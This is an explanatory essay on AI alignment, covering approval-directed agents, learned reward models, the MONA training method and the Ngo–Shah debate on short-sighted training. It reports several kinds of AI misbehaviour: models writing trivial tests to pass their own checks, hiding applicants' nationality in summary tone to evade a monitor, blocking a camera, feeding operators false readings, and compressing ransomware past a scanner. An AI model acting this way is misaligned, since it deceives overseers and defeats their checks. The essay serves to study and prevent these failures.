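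In one task, a robot had to open a drawer. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher true reward, and when he had a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. A robot that only imitated demonstrations opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With the gentlest search based on the learned scores, the robot opened it in all 20 runs, but with harder searches it never opened it in 20 runs. Searching with the true reward instead improved on imitation, so the learned scores caused the failures.

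More training data did not reliably solve the problem. With 2,000 simulated comparisons, searching harder raised the robot's true performance from 899 to 948 on the drawer task but cut it from 977 to 319 on a plate-sliding task. The scorer's accuracy on ordinary comparisons was little help in predicting such drops. It stayed between 75% and 97% across the experiments, while true performance fell by as much as 76%.

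Bakshi and Bose also calculate how bad the results could be. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the available plans, and let $s$ measure how far the planner concentrates on the plans with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{predicted gain} - \sigma s.$$

If the planner gives all its weight to the best-looking of $N$ plans, $s$ is $\sqrt{N-1}$. For 100 plans and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the scorer could overestimate the chosen plan by almost 10. This worst case arises when nearly all the error falls on a single plan, such as one that exploits a feature missing from the training clips. If the errors are independent and the plans equally good, the average overestimate is 2.5.

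They estimated the scorer's errors from 100 ranked pairs of the robot's possible plans, then used the formula to decide how hard the robot should search. This was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks the robot kept only 86% to 94% of the performance it had achieved by imitation. The remedy also cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

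A valuation can also be wrong in a way that extra examples cannot correct. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes such a case in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). People label examples of bridge-building and of other activities to teach an AI to value bridge-building. But the AI could learn to value "situations that people labelled as bridge-building". Like the human simulator in the vault example, this concept fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. No further example would rule it out, because to do so the example would have to be labelled as both bridge-building and something else.

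Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. A bridge built there would still count as a bridge under the intended concept. This requires the AI to explain its concepts in terms people understand, which he considers a large problem in its own right.

### Searching for approval selects the overseer's errors

An AI with an approval target avoids these failures because it does not choose by its own forecast or valuation. But the overseer's ratings contain errors too. Suppose he rates 1,000 equally good plans, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the AI takes the plan with the highest rating, he will have overestimated that plan by 3.2 on average, the same as if the AI had made the errors itself.

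If the AI predicts the overseer's ratings instead of collecting them, errors it can't foresee, such as those he makes when tired, average out. But if it knows that he always underestimates storms, it can predict that he will give high ratings to plans that work only in good weather. Those plans will then rank highest in the search, no matter how accurately the AI predicts his ratings.

The AI's errors in predicting the overseer's ratings add to the overseer's errors. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the AI will overestimate the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans by about 4.6. An AI with an outcome-preference target would overestimate it by the same amount if its forecast and its valuation each contributed an error of that size. The optimizer's curse is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer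 either target.

The overseer's errors matter even if he considers one plan at a time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the effect of such errors when developers accept every change to an AI system that appears to be an improvement on a noisy test, and the same arithmetic applies to an overseer. Suppose every plan he sees is harmful, with a true value of −1, and his estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If he approves each plan whose value he estimates as positive, he will approve about 16% of them and will have overestimated those by 1.53 on average. An AI that proposes enough harmful plans will therefore get some of them approved, even if it knows nothing about his weaknesses.

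*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found evidence of a similar effect in language models. After training with RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from the evaluator, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. The model improved its ratings partly by becoming more misleading. On a set of shopping conversations, it used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled customers with statements that were literally true.

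### Christiano's argument that approval fails gracefully

Christiano accepts that overseers make mistakes but argues that an approval-directed AI "fails gracefully", meaning that small mistakes in its design do limited damage. In his main example, Hugh feels apathetic and rates Arthur's actions only superficially. Christiano expects Arthur would then work carelessly, and someone would soon notice and correct the problem. An AI with slightly wrong goals might instead pursue them energetically and hide the mistake from its designers, because correction would stop it from achieving those goals.

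He makes a similar argument about mistakes in Arthur's predictions. He expects that if Arthur simply misunderstands what Hugh wants, Arthur will be inactive rather than hostile. He points out that even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that bring him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

This matters most for drastic actions. An AI that wanted to learn a user's values as accurately as possible might conclude that the best method was to take the user's brain apart. If its valuation gave too little weight to the user's survival, nothing in its calculation would stop it. An AI with an approval target would avoid this as long as it predicted that the user would object. Likewise, if the user tells an AI to turn off but the AI believes it could serve him better by continuing to run, an approval target favours turning off as long as the user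 would rate that more highly. The AI's belief may be mistaken, and the user can correct it only if the AI stops.

Whether the apathetic overseer is dangerous depends on what his carelessness makes him miss. If he gives nearly everything the same middling rating, the AI has no reason to prefer dangerous plans. But if he rates highly anything that sounds confident, an AI that searches thousands of plans will find one that sounds very confident and may be terrible. Christiano adds that people would notice the problem quickly "unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake". The user who gives a better rating when the AI hides an installation error also rewards concealment, but unknowingly.

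Christiano admits in the same essay that an AI that maximises Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He proposes making the AI's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then search for a certain kind of plan only if Hugh would approve of that search, and Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for plans that exploit his confusion.

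One reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level, because he can also misjudge a decision about where to search. Another replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that suggests actions, but conceded that even an unintelligent process will find actions he misjudges if it searches long enough. Approval is therefore safest when the AI considers a modest number of ordinary plans, but that restriction also limits how much the AI can improve on what Hugh would have done.

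### Ratings the overseer gives now and ratings he will give later

In the cases so far, the overseer made mistakes without the AI's influence. An AI might also cause his mistakes, and whether it gains by doing so depends on when he gives the rating.

Suppose the reservoir's AI is choosing between two plans on the evening before a storm. It can release water, which will annoy the farmers, or hold the water and show the operator false readings that make the river look calm. If it maximises the rating the operator will give tomorrow, it may expect 6 out of 10 for the release and 9 for the deception, because he will believe the night passed without trouble. If it instead describes both plans to him this evening and uses his ratings to choose, he might give 7 to the release and 0 to the deception. The AI then has no reason to deceive him, even if the deception would work perfectly.

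Demski compares this with an earlier solution to a simpler problem, *wireheading*, in which an AI interferes with the source of its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An AI that maximises the reward it will receive has an incentive to rewrite the program that calculates the reward. The solution is to have the AI evaluate its plans using the current program. A plan to rewrite the program so that everything scores 10 then gets a low score, because it achieves nothing useful by the current program's standards.

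Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". The hard problem arises when the program measures how much a human likes the results. The AI then has no reason to alter the program, but it still gains by manipulating the human. Approval-directed agents apply the same solution again by submitting each action to the human's current judgment, before the AI has influenced it.

Judging plans in advance removes the reward for deceiving the overseer later, but a plan can still win approval by misleading him while he reads it. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined a computer powerful enough to describe every possible action to a simulated copy of Hugh, the overseer, who turns a dial to show his approval. Among so many descriptions, the computer might find one that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into turning the dial all the way up. The action itself need not influence the real Hugh at all.

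The two kinds of rating can also be hard to keep apart. In the version of Christiano's proposal where Arthur learns from examples, Hugh may rate an action long after Arthur has taken it. Arthur therefore has to predict what Hugh will say in the future, which may depend on what Arthur does in the meantime. Christiano expects that Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, but he would not want to use this version when the stakes are high.

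### A learned stand-in for the overseer

Demski asked how people could trust an approval-directed agent's learned model of human judgment, and how such an agent could compete with an AI that plans ahead. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restated both difficulties and suggested that human pride might offer a clue to solving them.

No human can inspect an AI's plans as it thinks. A person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and Byrnes thinks useful AI systems would have to do the equivalent of many people's work. Their plans would also be expressed in terms of a world model that people can't read. The AI therefore needs a learned model to rate plans in the overseer's place, and that model's ratings will sometimes differ from the overseer's. If it badly overrates one plan in 10,000, an AI that considers a million plans will find about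 100 overrated ones, and will tend to choose them because of their high ratings.

One existing kind of stand-in is the reward model, which is often used to score several responses from a language model so that the user sees the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this can go wrong when the reward model is accurate only for typical responses, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of responses whose quality is uncertain. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, under mild conditions and with a well-chosen number of responses, the method is as good as any other at producing answers that win head-to-head comparisons. They agree that it remains open to reward hacking, and offer a variant that provably avoids this in their setting. Both papers support using a stand-in to choose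 among a limited number of fairly normal options.

Byrnes's second difficulty is that a stand-in for the overseer cannot judge ideas the overseer has never encountered. An AI trying to invent a technology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The overseer doesn't know what it means, so an accurate imitation of him wouldn't either. Christiano hoped to solve this by having people and AI systems work together as increasingly capable overseers. Byrnes doubts that these methods would work well enough to produce very powerful AI, but he still thinks approval-directed agents may be a good idea.

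Byrnes's evidence comes from people who take pride in being honest. Suppose Alex admires someone who values honesty, and badly wants that person's approval. Alex could get it by tricking his hero into believing he is honest. But when he imagines what his hero would think of this plan, the thought is unpleasant enough to put him off, even if he is sure the trick would succeed. The imagined hero judges the plan before Alex carries it out, just as the present overseer judges an approval-directed AI's plans. Byrnes attributes the unpleasant feeling, and the pleasure of living up to the hero's standards, to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward".

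If he is right, the human brain shows that a generally intelligent system can work this way. The example also suggests a partial answer to his second difficulty. A physicist can try to be as honest as her hero while developing a theory the hero could not understand, because she consults the imagined hero only about how to behave and relies on her own judgment for the physics.

Byrnes notes that Alex responds to what he believes his hero thinks, which may differ from what the hero does think, and that Alex may go ahead with the trick anyway if he has strong enough reasons. A commenter added that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Alex's hero could tell him that he has misunderstood, unless the hero is dead or fictional. Byrnes does not claim to have a plan for building safe AI from this mechanism and says he does not know whether one exists.

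## Whether training on the overseer's foresight is safer

If an overseer judges a plan before the AI carries it out, the AI has no reason to deceive him afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning can give the AI a reason again, because it credits an action with every later reward, including any the AI earned by deceiving someone. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to train an AI on the overseer's foresight instead, and tested it on three small tasks. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, had argued in 2020 about whether this kind of training makes an AI safer.

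### How MONA scores an action

MONA reinforces each action only by the score it receives at the time. In situation $s$, the AI learns to take the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's rating of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. In many tasks $r^I$ is zero until the end, so the early steps depend on the rating alone. The overseer must not base that rating on what the action turned out to cause.

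Suppose the reservoir's AI can cover the town's flood sensor in the evening, which reduces its reward by 1. The sensor will then read "dry" the next day whatever happens, and the AI will receive 10 for holding the water. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can expect to receive 4. Ordinary training without discounting credits the evening's action with the next day's reward, so covering the sensor scores −1 + 10 = 9, and leaving it alone scores 4. MONA doesn't count the next day's reward towards the evening's action. An operator who sees no use in covering a sensor rates it 0, so covering it scores −1 and leaving it alone scores 0, even if he hasn't worked out what the AI would gain by covering it.

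Covering the sensor and then holding the water is what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, because it takes at least two steps and neither would earn the high reward alone. In *single-step reward hacking*, one bad action earns a high reward by itself. Scalable oversight, one family of remedies, is meant to help overseers tell good behaviour from bad in more cases. MONA is instead meant to keep the AI to strategies that overseers already understand.

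A theorem in the paper generalizes the sensor example. An AI has a "control incentive" over something if controlling that thing could raise the AI's score. To find these incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then look for chains that lead from an action to a reward used to score that action. In ordinary training, one such chain runs from covering the sensor, through the false reading, to the next day's reward. Chains like this give the AI control incentives over all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, it has them only over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's rating.

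The AI still has an incentive to control the operator's rating, so it can gain by making him believe that a bad action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what would raise the AI's score, and a trained AI may do things that its training never rewarded.

Short-sighted training can still produce a competent AI. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the rating always equals the value of the best possible continuation, MONA produces the best possible policy. They also prove a result about imperfect experts. Suppose a chess player rates each move by how well he would do if he took over the game after it. An AI that always takes the highest-rated move will do at least as well as he does, and may do better, because it can improve on his choice at every turn. The proof assumes that he judges his own prospects correctly.

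### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was given programming problems. For each problem, it first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and its expected output, and then wrote a program. An AI judge scored the tests on whether the inputs were valid and the outputs correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

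This arrangement can reward cheating. If the task is to count certain items in a list, the model can write tests that all use an empty list, so a program that always returns 0 passes every test. The researchers also had better tests of their own, which they used only to measure how good the programs really were.

In one experiment, ten models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores. The only difference was whether the program's success was credited to the choice of tests. The ordinary models learned to write easy tests, which let bad programs score highly. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests, but their programs did better on the hidden tests. Models in both groups tried cheating during training, so the MONA models did not avoid it simply because they never came across it.

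It is less clear why the MONA models wrote good tests. In a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Daniel Filan pointed out that if the judge checks only correctness, an easy test scores as well as a thorough one, and nothing in MONA favours the thorough one. Lindner replied that the judge probably favoured more comprehensive tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers the judge's bias realistic, since a person would also find ten nearly identical tests odd. On this account, MONA removed the pressure to write easy tests, while the judge's bias and the model's existing habits made the tests good.

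In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. The model scored 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

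Models in ordinary training scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. They had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, one summary favourably described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary stressed how little money she had left and said that this needed careful consideration. Across many applications, switching the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary models' accuracy but made no difference to the MONA models, which scored about 0.4.

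The overseer's foresight contributed little to this result. In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and ordinary training still produced hidden codes. The MONA models also didn't need much guidance to write useful summaries. Lindner noted that the applications contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so a model could simply repeat everything. The experiment is good evidence that cutting the link between the two steps removed the incentive to hide information, but weak evidence that an overseer can guide a difficult task.

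Filan also raised the problem that a summary might reveal nationality by accident, for instance through a slight change in wording, and MONA would still reward the second step for noticing it. Lindner thought this might happen with stronger training, though he expected such accidents to be much rarer when the hidden message had to convey more than a choice between two nationalities.

The third experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The AI earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. But the AI could block the camera with one box, push in the other undetected and then push in the first, earning nearly 2 instead of nearly 1.

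For MONA, the researchers calculated the approval ratings from a program that always behaved as intended. The AI then learned to push in one box, while an AI that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the MONA team's released data. After ordinary training, a neural network hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After training with MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

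Farquhar and colleagues also took a network that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an AI has already learned, at least when the overseer's ratings are exact. They were exact here because the researchers had already worked out good behaviour for every position on the grid.

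### Training with poor foresight

To imitate a less reliable overseer, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the ratings in the grid experiment. The short-sighted AI behaved as intended less consistently when the errors were larger.

They could make up for this by crediting each action with the rewards from the next few steps, so that the overseer's rating covered only what came after. Even with large errors in the ratings, some planning horizons were long enough for the AI to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera. Without approval ratings, the AI needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked the reward less than an AI trained with very inaccurate ratings.

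The more complicated the hack was, the further ahead the AI could safely plan. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the safe horizon grew with the number of boxes (one, two or three) the AI needed to block the camera. Outside an experiment, developers wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

A longer horizon does not always bring better results or more hacking. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an AI that considers only the next step earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it follows a path that looks better over two steps but ends badly. A short-sighted AI can also take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step looks good for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that MONA rules out multi-step hacking,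 but they consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

A real overseer's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, so modelling them as random errors is optimistic. Heath, an independent researcher, tried a more realistic setup in which simple statistical models learned to give the ratings. One model estimated the probability that an action belonged to an intended course of behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval rating was the difference between the two.

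The best AI trained on these learned ratings never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training. The run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most configurations only once. An AI that fails this often also has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned ratings are safe. The second model also needed examples of hacking to learn from, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise a hack.

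### Ratings that depend on results

An overseer might try to improve her forecasts by checking how an action would turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and rated the summary by the accuracy of the copy's decision, instead of having a monitor rate it.

The AI learned to describe applicants more or less favourably according to their nationality, and the fixed model's decisions followed the tone of the descriptions. Reward hacking returned even though each step received credit only for its own rating, because the rating now included the result of the next step.

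Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for the overseer to rate an action, and they expect the rating to become less safe the more it depends on results. The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help her if she finished the task herself. A less cautious one predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on. This allows plans that she can evaluate but could not carry out, and the main experiments were meant to represent this kind of rating. She could also finish the task herself in a simulator, or let the AI finish it there. If she waits for the real outcome and assigns credit as ordinary training would, MONA becomes equivalent to ordinary training.

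Shah suggested that the overseer could watch the whole sequence of events before rating each action. Ngo argued that this would restore the incentive to manipulate her, and the loan result fits that objection. Suppose the reservoir's AI spends five days sending reassuring reports, and on the sixth the operator wrongly believes that everything is in excellent order. If he looks back over the week, he will give all five reports high ratings. Ordinary training would have had the same effect by giving one large reward on the sixth day, which the training algorithm would credit to the earlier reports.

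Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps should not wait that many steps before giving a rating. MONA makes this a rule, so its overseer cannot learn from results that would have corrected an honest mistake, such as a flood that followed a decision he had rated highly.

The choice between foresight and hindsight feedback therefore depends partly on which kind of hacking is more dangerous. Liang and colleagues used simulated hindsight to discourage a single-step hack, in which a chatbot misleads shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight feedback will be safer for future systems more capable than people, as long as other methods deal with single-step hacks. Lindner expects multi-step hacks to be more severe and much harder to fix, because an AI that acts for longer can do more and reach situations that people no longer understand.

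### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it gives up

In the programming task, a MONA model still occasionally wrote ten good tests and then a program that recognised those ten inputs and printed the expected outputs, although the penalty for long code discouraged this. Flattery is another example, since a single flattering answer can earn a high rating immediately.

How much MONA prevents depends on what counts as a single step. Lindner suggests having an agent work for an hour and then rating its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. He would choose the longest step in which the AI could not cause a catastrophe or begin a plan that people could not stop. For a very capable AI, that step might be too short to be practical. Better oversight would allow longer steps, because overseers could judge more work at once.

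MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure about that move and thought some openings invented by later Go programs were better examples, because people needed to see about ten more moves to understand them.

Lindner is optimistic about how much capability would remain. When he advises students, he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would not have thought of himself. An AI that learned from such judgments could become a better researcher than he is. Filan proposed measuring the loss of capability by training a Go program on a good amateur's approval ratings and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but thought the program probably could not learn AlphaGo's move 37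 from those ratings.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could watch for reward hacking and correct it. But they warned against training an AI to avoid detection by a monitor. Suppose an agent whose task is to make money discovers that it can email ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and penalise it whenever the scanner flags the code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The loan experiment produced a harmless version of the same behaviour.

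Lindner thinks RLHF is already similar to MONA, because developers usually optimise one response at a time. MONA would therefore make the most difference to agents that take many actions before anyone judges the result.

### Ngo's equivalence argument

Ngo disputed that short-sighted training would make an AI safer. He argued that any ratings an overseer gives to actions can be turned into rewards that favour exactly the same choices under ordinary training.

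Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. Ngo's equivalent reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

The last term is the discounted rating of the best action available next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Adding the last term back to the reward $R$ gives $M(s,a)$, so the overseer's ratings are the optimal action values for $R$.

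For example, suppose an AI runs a delivery van for two days. On Monday it can take the van for a service or make deliveries, and on Tuesday it can make deliveries or stay at the depot. The overseer gives the ratings below, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Situation | Action | Overseer's rating | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Service the van | 8 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Monday | Make deliveries | 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
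| Tuesday, after a service | Make deliveries | 10 | 10 |
| Tuesday, without a service | Make deliveries | 5 | 5 |
| Tuesday, in either case | Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |

An AI with short-sighted training services the van on Monday because the overseer scores that 8 and the alternative 6. An AI with ordinary training on the equivalent rewards makes the same choice because −2 + 10 = 8 is more than 1 + 5 = 6. The overseer's 8 already takes Tuesday's deliveries into account, so the first AI might have to think about Tuesday too to predict the overseer's score in an unfamiliar situation. Ngo concluded that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking, and that an AI trained this way could make dangerous long-term plans for the same reasons as any other AI.

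Shah agreed about the thinking but still saw no reason to convert approval into rewards, because the AI would then have to work out how much Monday's service contributes to Tuesday's deliveries, which the overseer has already done. Ngo accepted that conversion alone would make learning harder, but he thought ordinary training has an advantage when the overseer can use later rewards to correct her earlier misjudgments.

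Ngo's argument is compatible with the MONA experiments, because ordinary training in those experiments used a different reward from the one his formula gives. The researchers added the score for the tests to the score for the program, so easy tests earned the AI more later. Ngo's reward would take the test score and subtract the best score the AI could then achieve with its program. Easy tests might raise that later score from 0.6 to 1, but the deduction would rise by the same amount, leaving the AI no better off. Ordinary training can thus have the same incentives as MONA if it uses this unusual reward, but the two methods give different incentives with the rewards that developers normally write.

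Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the equivalence fails if rewards may depend only on outcomes. Suppose two actions lead to the same outcome, but the overseer rates one 8 and the other 1 because the second breaks a promise. A reward based only on the outcome must be the same for both, so unlike approval, it can't reflect an objection to the method. Ngo's reward can differ between them only because it may depend on the action itself.

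Turner also argued that the formula doesn't show that approval is dangerous, because it works even for ratings chosen at random, and there is no reason to expect an AI that follows random ratings to seek power. Whether approval leads to dangerous behaviour depends on how the overseer arrives at her ratings.

The equivalence also requires that the AI cannot interfere with its training, as Ngo acknowledged. If the AI can raise its feedback at certain moments, ordinary training encourages it to bring those moments about, and short-sighted training does so much less. Ngo thought this difference mattered little in practice, because an AI was unlikely to discover by chance how to rewrite its training program, and one that did so deliberately would already have dangerous intentions. In the grid experiment, the AI did learn to disable the camera under ordinary training, but the board was small enough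 to make this easy.

### An overseer misled by her own forecast

Ngo's other main objection was that an overseer can be manipulated by events that she only foresees. His example is an AI that writes novels one paragraph at a time, so that each piece is too short to influence the reader much. The AI plans a gripping novel full of pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer imagines the rest of the book. If she predicts it accurately, she imagines the propaganda too, and it may persuade her. She would then rate the first paragraph slightly higher, which would encourage the AI to plan this way.

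The overseer might foresee that the book will contain propaganda without imagining the actual words. But Ngo argued that she then cannot tell whether the propaganda will help it sell. If her forecasts are too vague for the propaganda to affect her, they may also be too vague to train a capable AI. To reward an AI for making the right bolt for a rocket, an overseer may need to foresee the rocket's design months in advance. Ngo thought engineering usually depends on exact details even more than persuasion does.

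The argument is strongest against an overseer who predicts what the AI will do next. If she instead imagines how she would finish the novel herself, her continuation will not contain the AI's propaganda. This is the most cautious kind of rating that Farquhar and colleagues describe, but with it she cannot reward an opening that only the AI would know how to continue.

Lindner accepts that a manipulative plan like the one in Ngo's example could earn the highest possible ratings. He doubts that training would produce it, because the example begins with an AI that already makes long-term plans against its overseer. Training changes an AI gradually, and the first steps towards such a plan would probably look strange or useless to the overseer.

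Filan answered with a story that doesn't require such an AI. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly toxic and makes people feel pleasantly dazed. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees that he will then approve of it, and therefore approves of it now. The AI learns to make the chemical a little stronger. Lindner had no reason to think the process would fail in this story. He said the problem was the rating, which had let the overseer's later approval influence his present approval.

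Lindner and Filan agreed that training on the overseer's foresight is dangerous when the overseer correctly expects a result that looks good but does not see why it looks good. An overseer who does not foresee the result won't reward the plan, and one who also foresees how the plan achieves it will reject it. Lindner found it hard to think of realistic examples of the dangerous case when the overseer is a person who imagines the steps himself. Filan suggested one in which the AI sets up a company with instructions to maximise profit. The overseer can correctly predict that the company will make money without knowing that it will do so by fraud.

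### Whether small errors in approval stay small

Shah's main argument for short-sighted training was that small errors in approval rarely reward catastrophes, whereas small errors in an ordinary reward can. Many simple rewards give an AI a reason to acquire resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Approval gives it that reason only if the overseer thinks acquiring power is the right action.

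One of Shah's examples was an AI in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. If each circle earns 1 point and finishing earns 100, more than 100 circles earn more than finishing. A person rating each action would have to approve the boat's turns repeatedly for the AI to learn to circle. Shah granted that a person handing out rewards directly would probably have prevented this too, but he argued that people find it easier to judge whether an action is sensible than to assign rewards that work well over a long period.

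Ngo replied with the example of an AI that gathers berries. Rewarding the AI for each berry gives it a reason to seek power. But an overseer who approves of actions because she expects them to produce more berries will also approve of actions that gain the AI useful power. Shah answered that she would disapprove once she saw the AI trying to take over the world. In Ngo's view, an overseer using an ordinary reward could just as well notice this and change the reward.

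Turner thought a dangerous plan would face a further obstacle under approval training, because many separate judgments, each about one action, would have to fit together to support it. Ngo did not consider the judgments separate. If the overseer always asks whether an action will lead to more berries, the same mistake about berries can affect every judgment.

This suggests a more exact version of Shah's claim. Small errors are likely to do limited damage if they are independent, as another participant in the discussion observed, but not if one mistaken conclusion affects many ratings. An operator who misreads a single report about the reservoir may approve one bad release, but one who believes the dam can hold twice as much water as it can may approve every step that leads to its collapse.

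Ngo and Shah eventually traced much of their disagreement to how overseers judge actions. Ngo expected an overseer of a capable AI to predict the consequences of an action and then rate them, so her approval would be only as safe as her judgment of outcomes. Shah thought people often judge by habits and rules instead. Most people, for example, don't calculate the consequences before they reject killing one person to give his organs to five others. But Shah saw no strong reason to prefer short-sighted training if the overseer were less capable than the AI being trained.

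The MONA experiments support part of Shah's claim. The judge of the tests and the monitor of the loan summaries both overlooked important faults, but those faults led to multi-step hacking only in ordinary training. However, neither the judge nor the monitor had to imagine a long series of future actions, and in the grid experiment a calculation replaced the overseer. So the experiments could not have shown an overseer being persuaded by something she foresaw, as happens in Ngo's novel. Because the experiments measured the AI systems' behavior, they also cannot settle whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted thinking.

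Lindner said the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings, but the language models available when the project began rarely tried sensible strategies on longer tasks. By mid-2025 he expected such tests to be much easier. A test of Ngo's objection would need an AI that can plan many steps ahead and an overseer who rates the first step by imagining the rest.

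## Whether people have preferences over unfamiliar futures

In the MONA experiments, it was easy to say what a good outcome would be, such as a program that worked or one box in the hole. A more capable AI could bring about outcomes that nobody has lived through, and people may have no preferences about them for the AI to learn. The worry is usually directed at outcome-preference targets. As an argument, it runs:

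1. An AI with an outcome-preference target needs a ranking of the outcomes it could bring about.
2. Many of these outcomes are unlike anything people have known.
3. People have no settled ranking of such outcomes.
4. So the AI must supply a ranking itself.

Suppose an AI decides how to spend a country's budget for medical research. One programme would lead to a future in which people live for about 500 years and rarely have children. Another would make people healthier within ordinary lifespans, and they would have children as they do now. The AI might forecast both futures perfectly and still not know which one people prefer.

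### How much of a ranking the AI needs

An AI with a modest task needs to know very little about its user's preferences. Christiano's narrow value learner only has to know that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives the examples of buying groceries, planning a trip and doing maths homework. In such cases people readily trade off one value against another, such as quality against cost, so a single score can represent what they want.

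The premise is more accurate for an AI at the ambitious end of Christiano's spectrum, which forecasts all the way to the outcomes people ultimately care about. Even this AI only has to compare the outcomes of actions it could take, but those actions may include funding research into ageing.

People can have firm preferences about outcomes they have never experienced, including unfamiliar ones that a capable AI could bring about. Almost everybody ranks a war that kills everyone below an ordinary year, though no such war has happened. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people build their preferences from reasons and values, such as health or honesty. They can often apply the same reasons to something new. This is harder when familiar reasons conflict, or when it is unclear whether they still apply. For example, a longer life is usually good and so is a society with children in it, but few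 people have had to weigh one against the other for a whole society.

The premise that people have no settled ranking of such outcomes could mean several things. The difference matters because an AI could solve only some of the resulting problems by learning more.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people evaluated bets in two ways. One pair of bets was:

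| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

People choosing between bets like these often took the safe one, but the same people often set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, and adjust too little for the chance of winning. They pay more attention to the chance when they choose.

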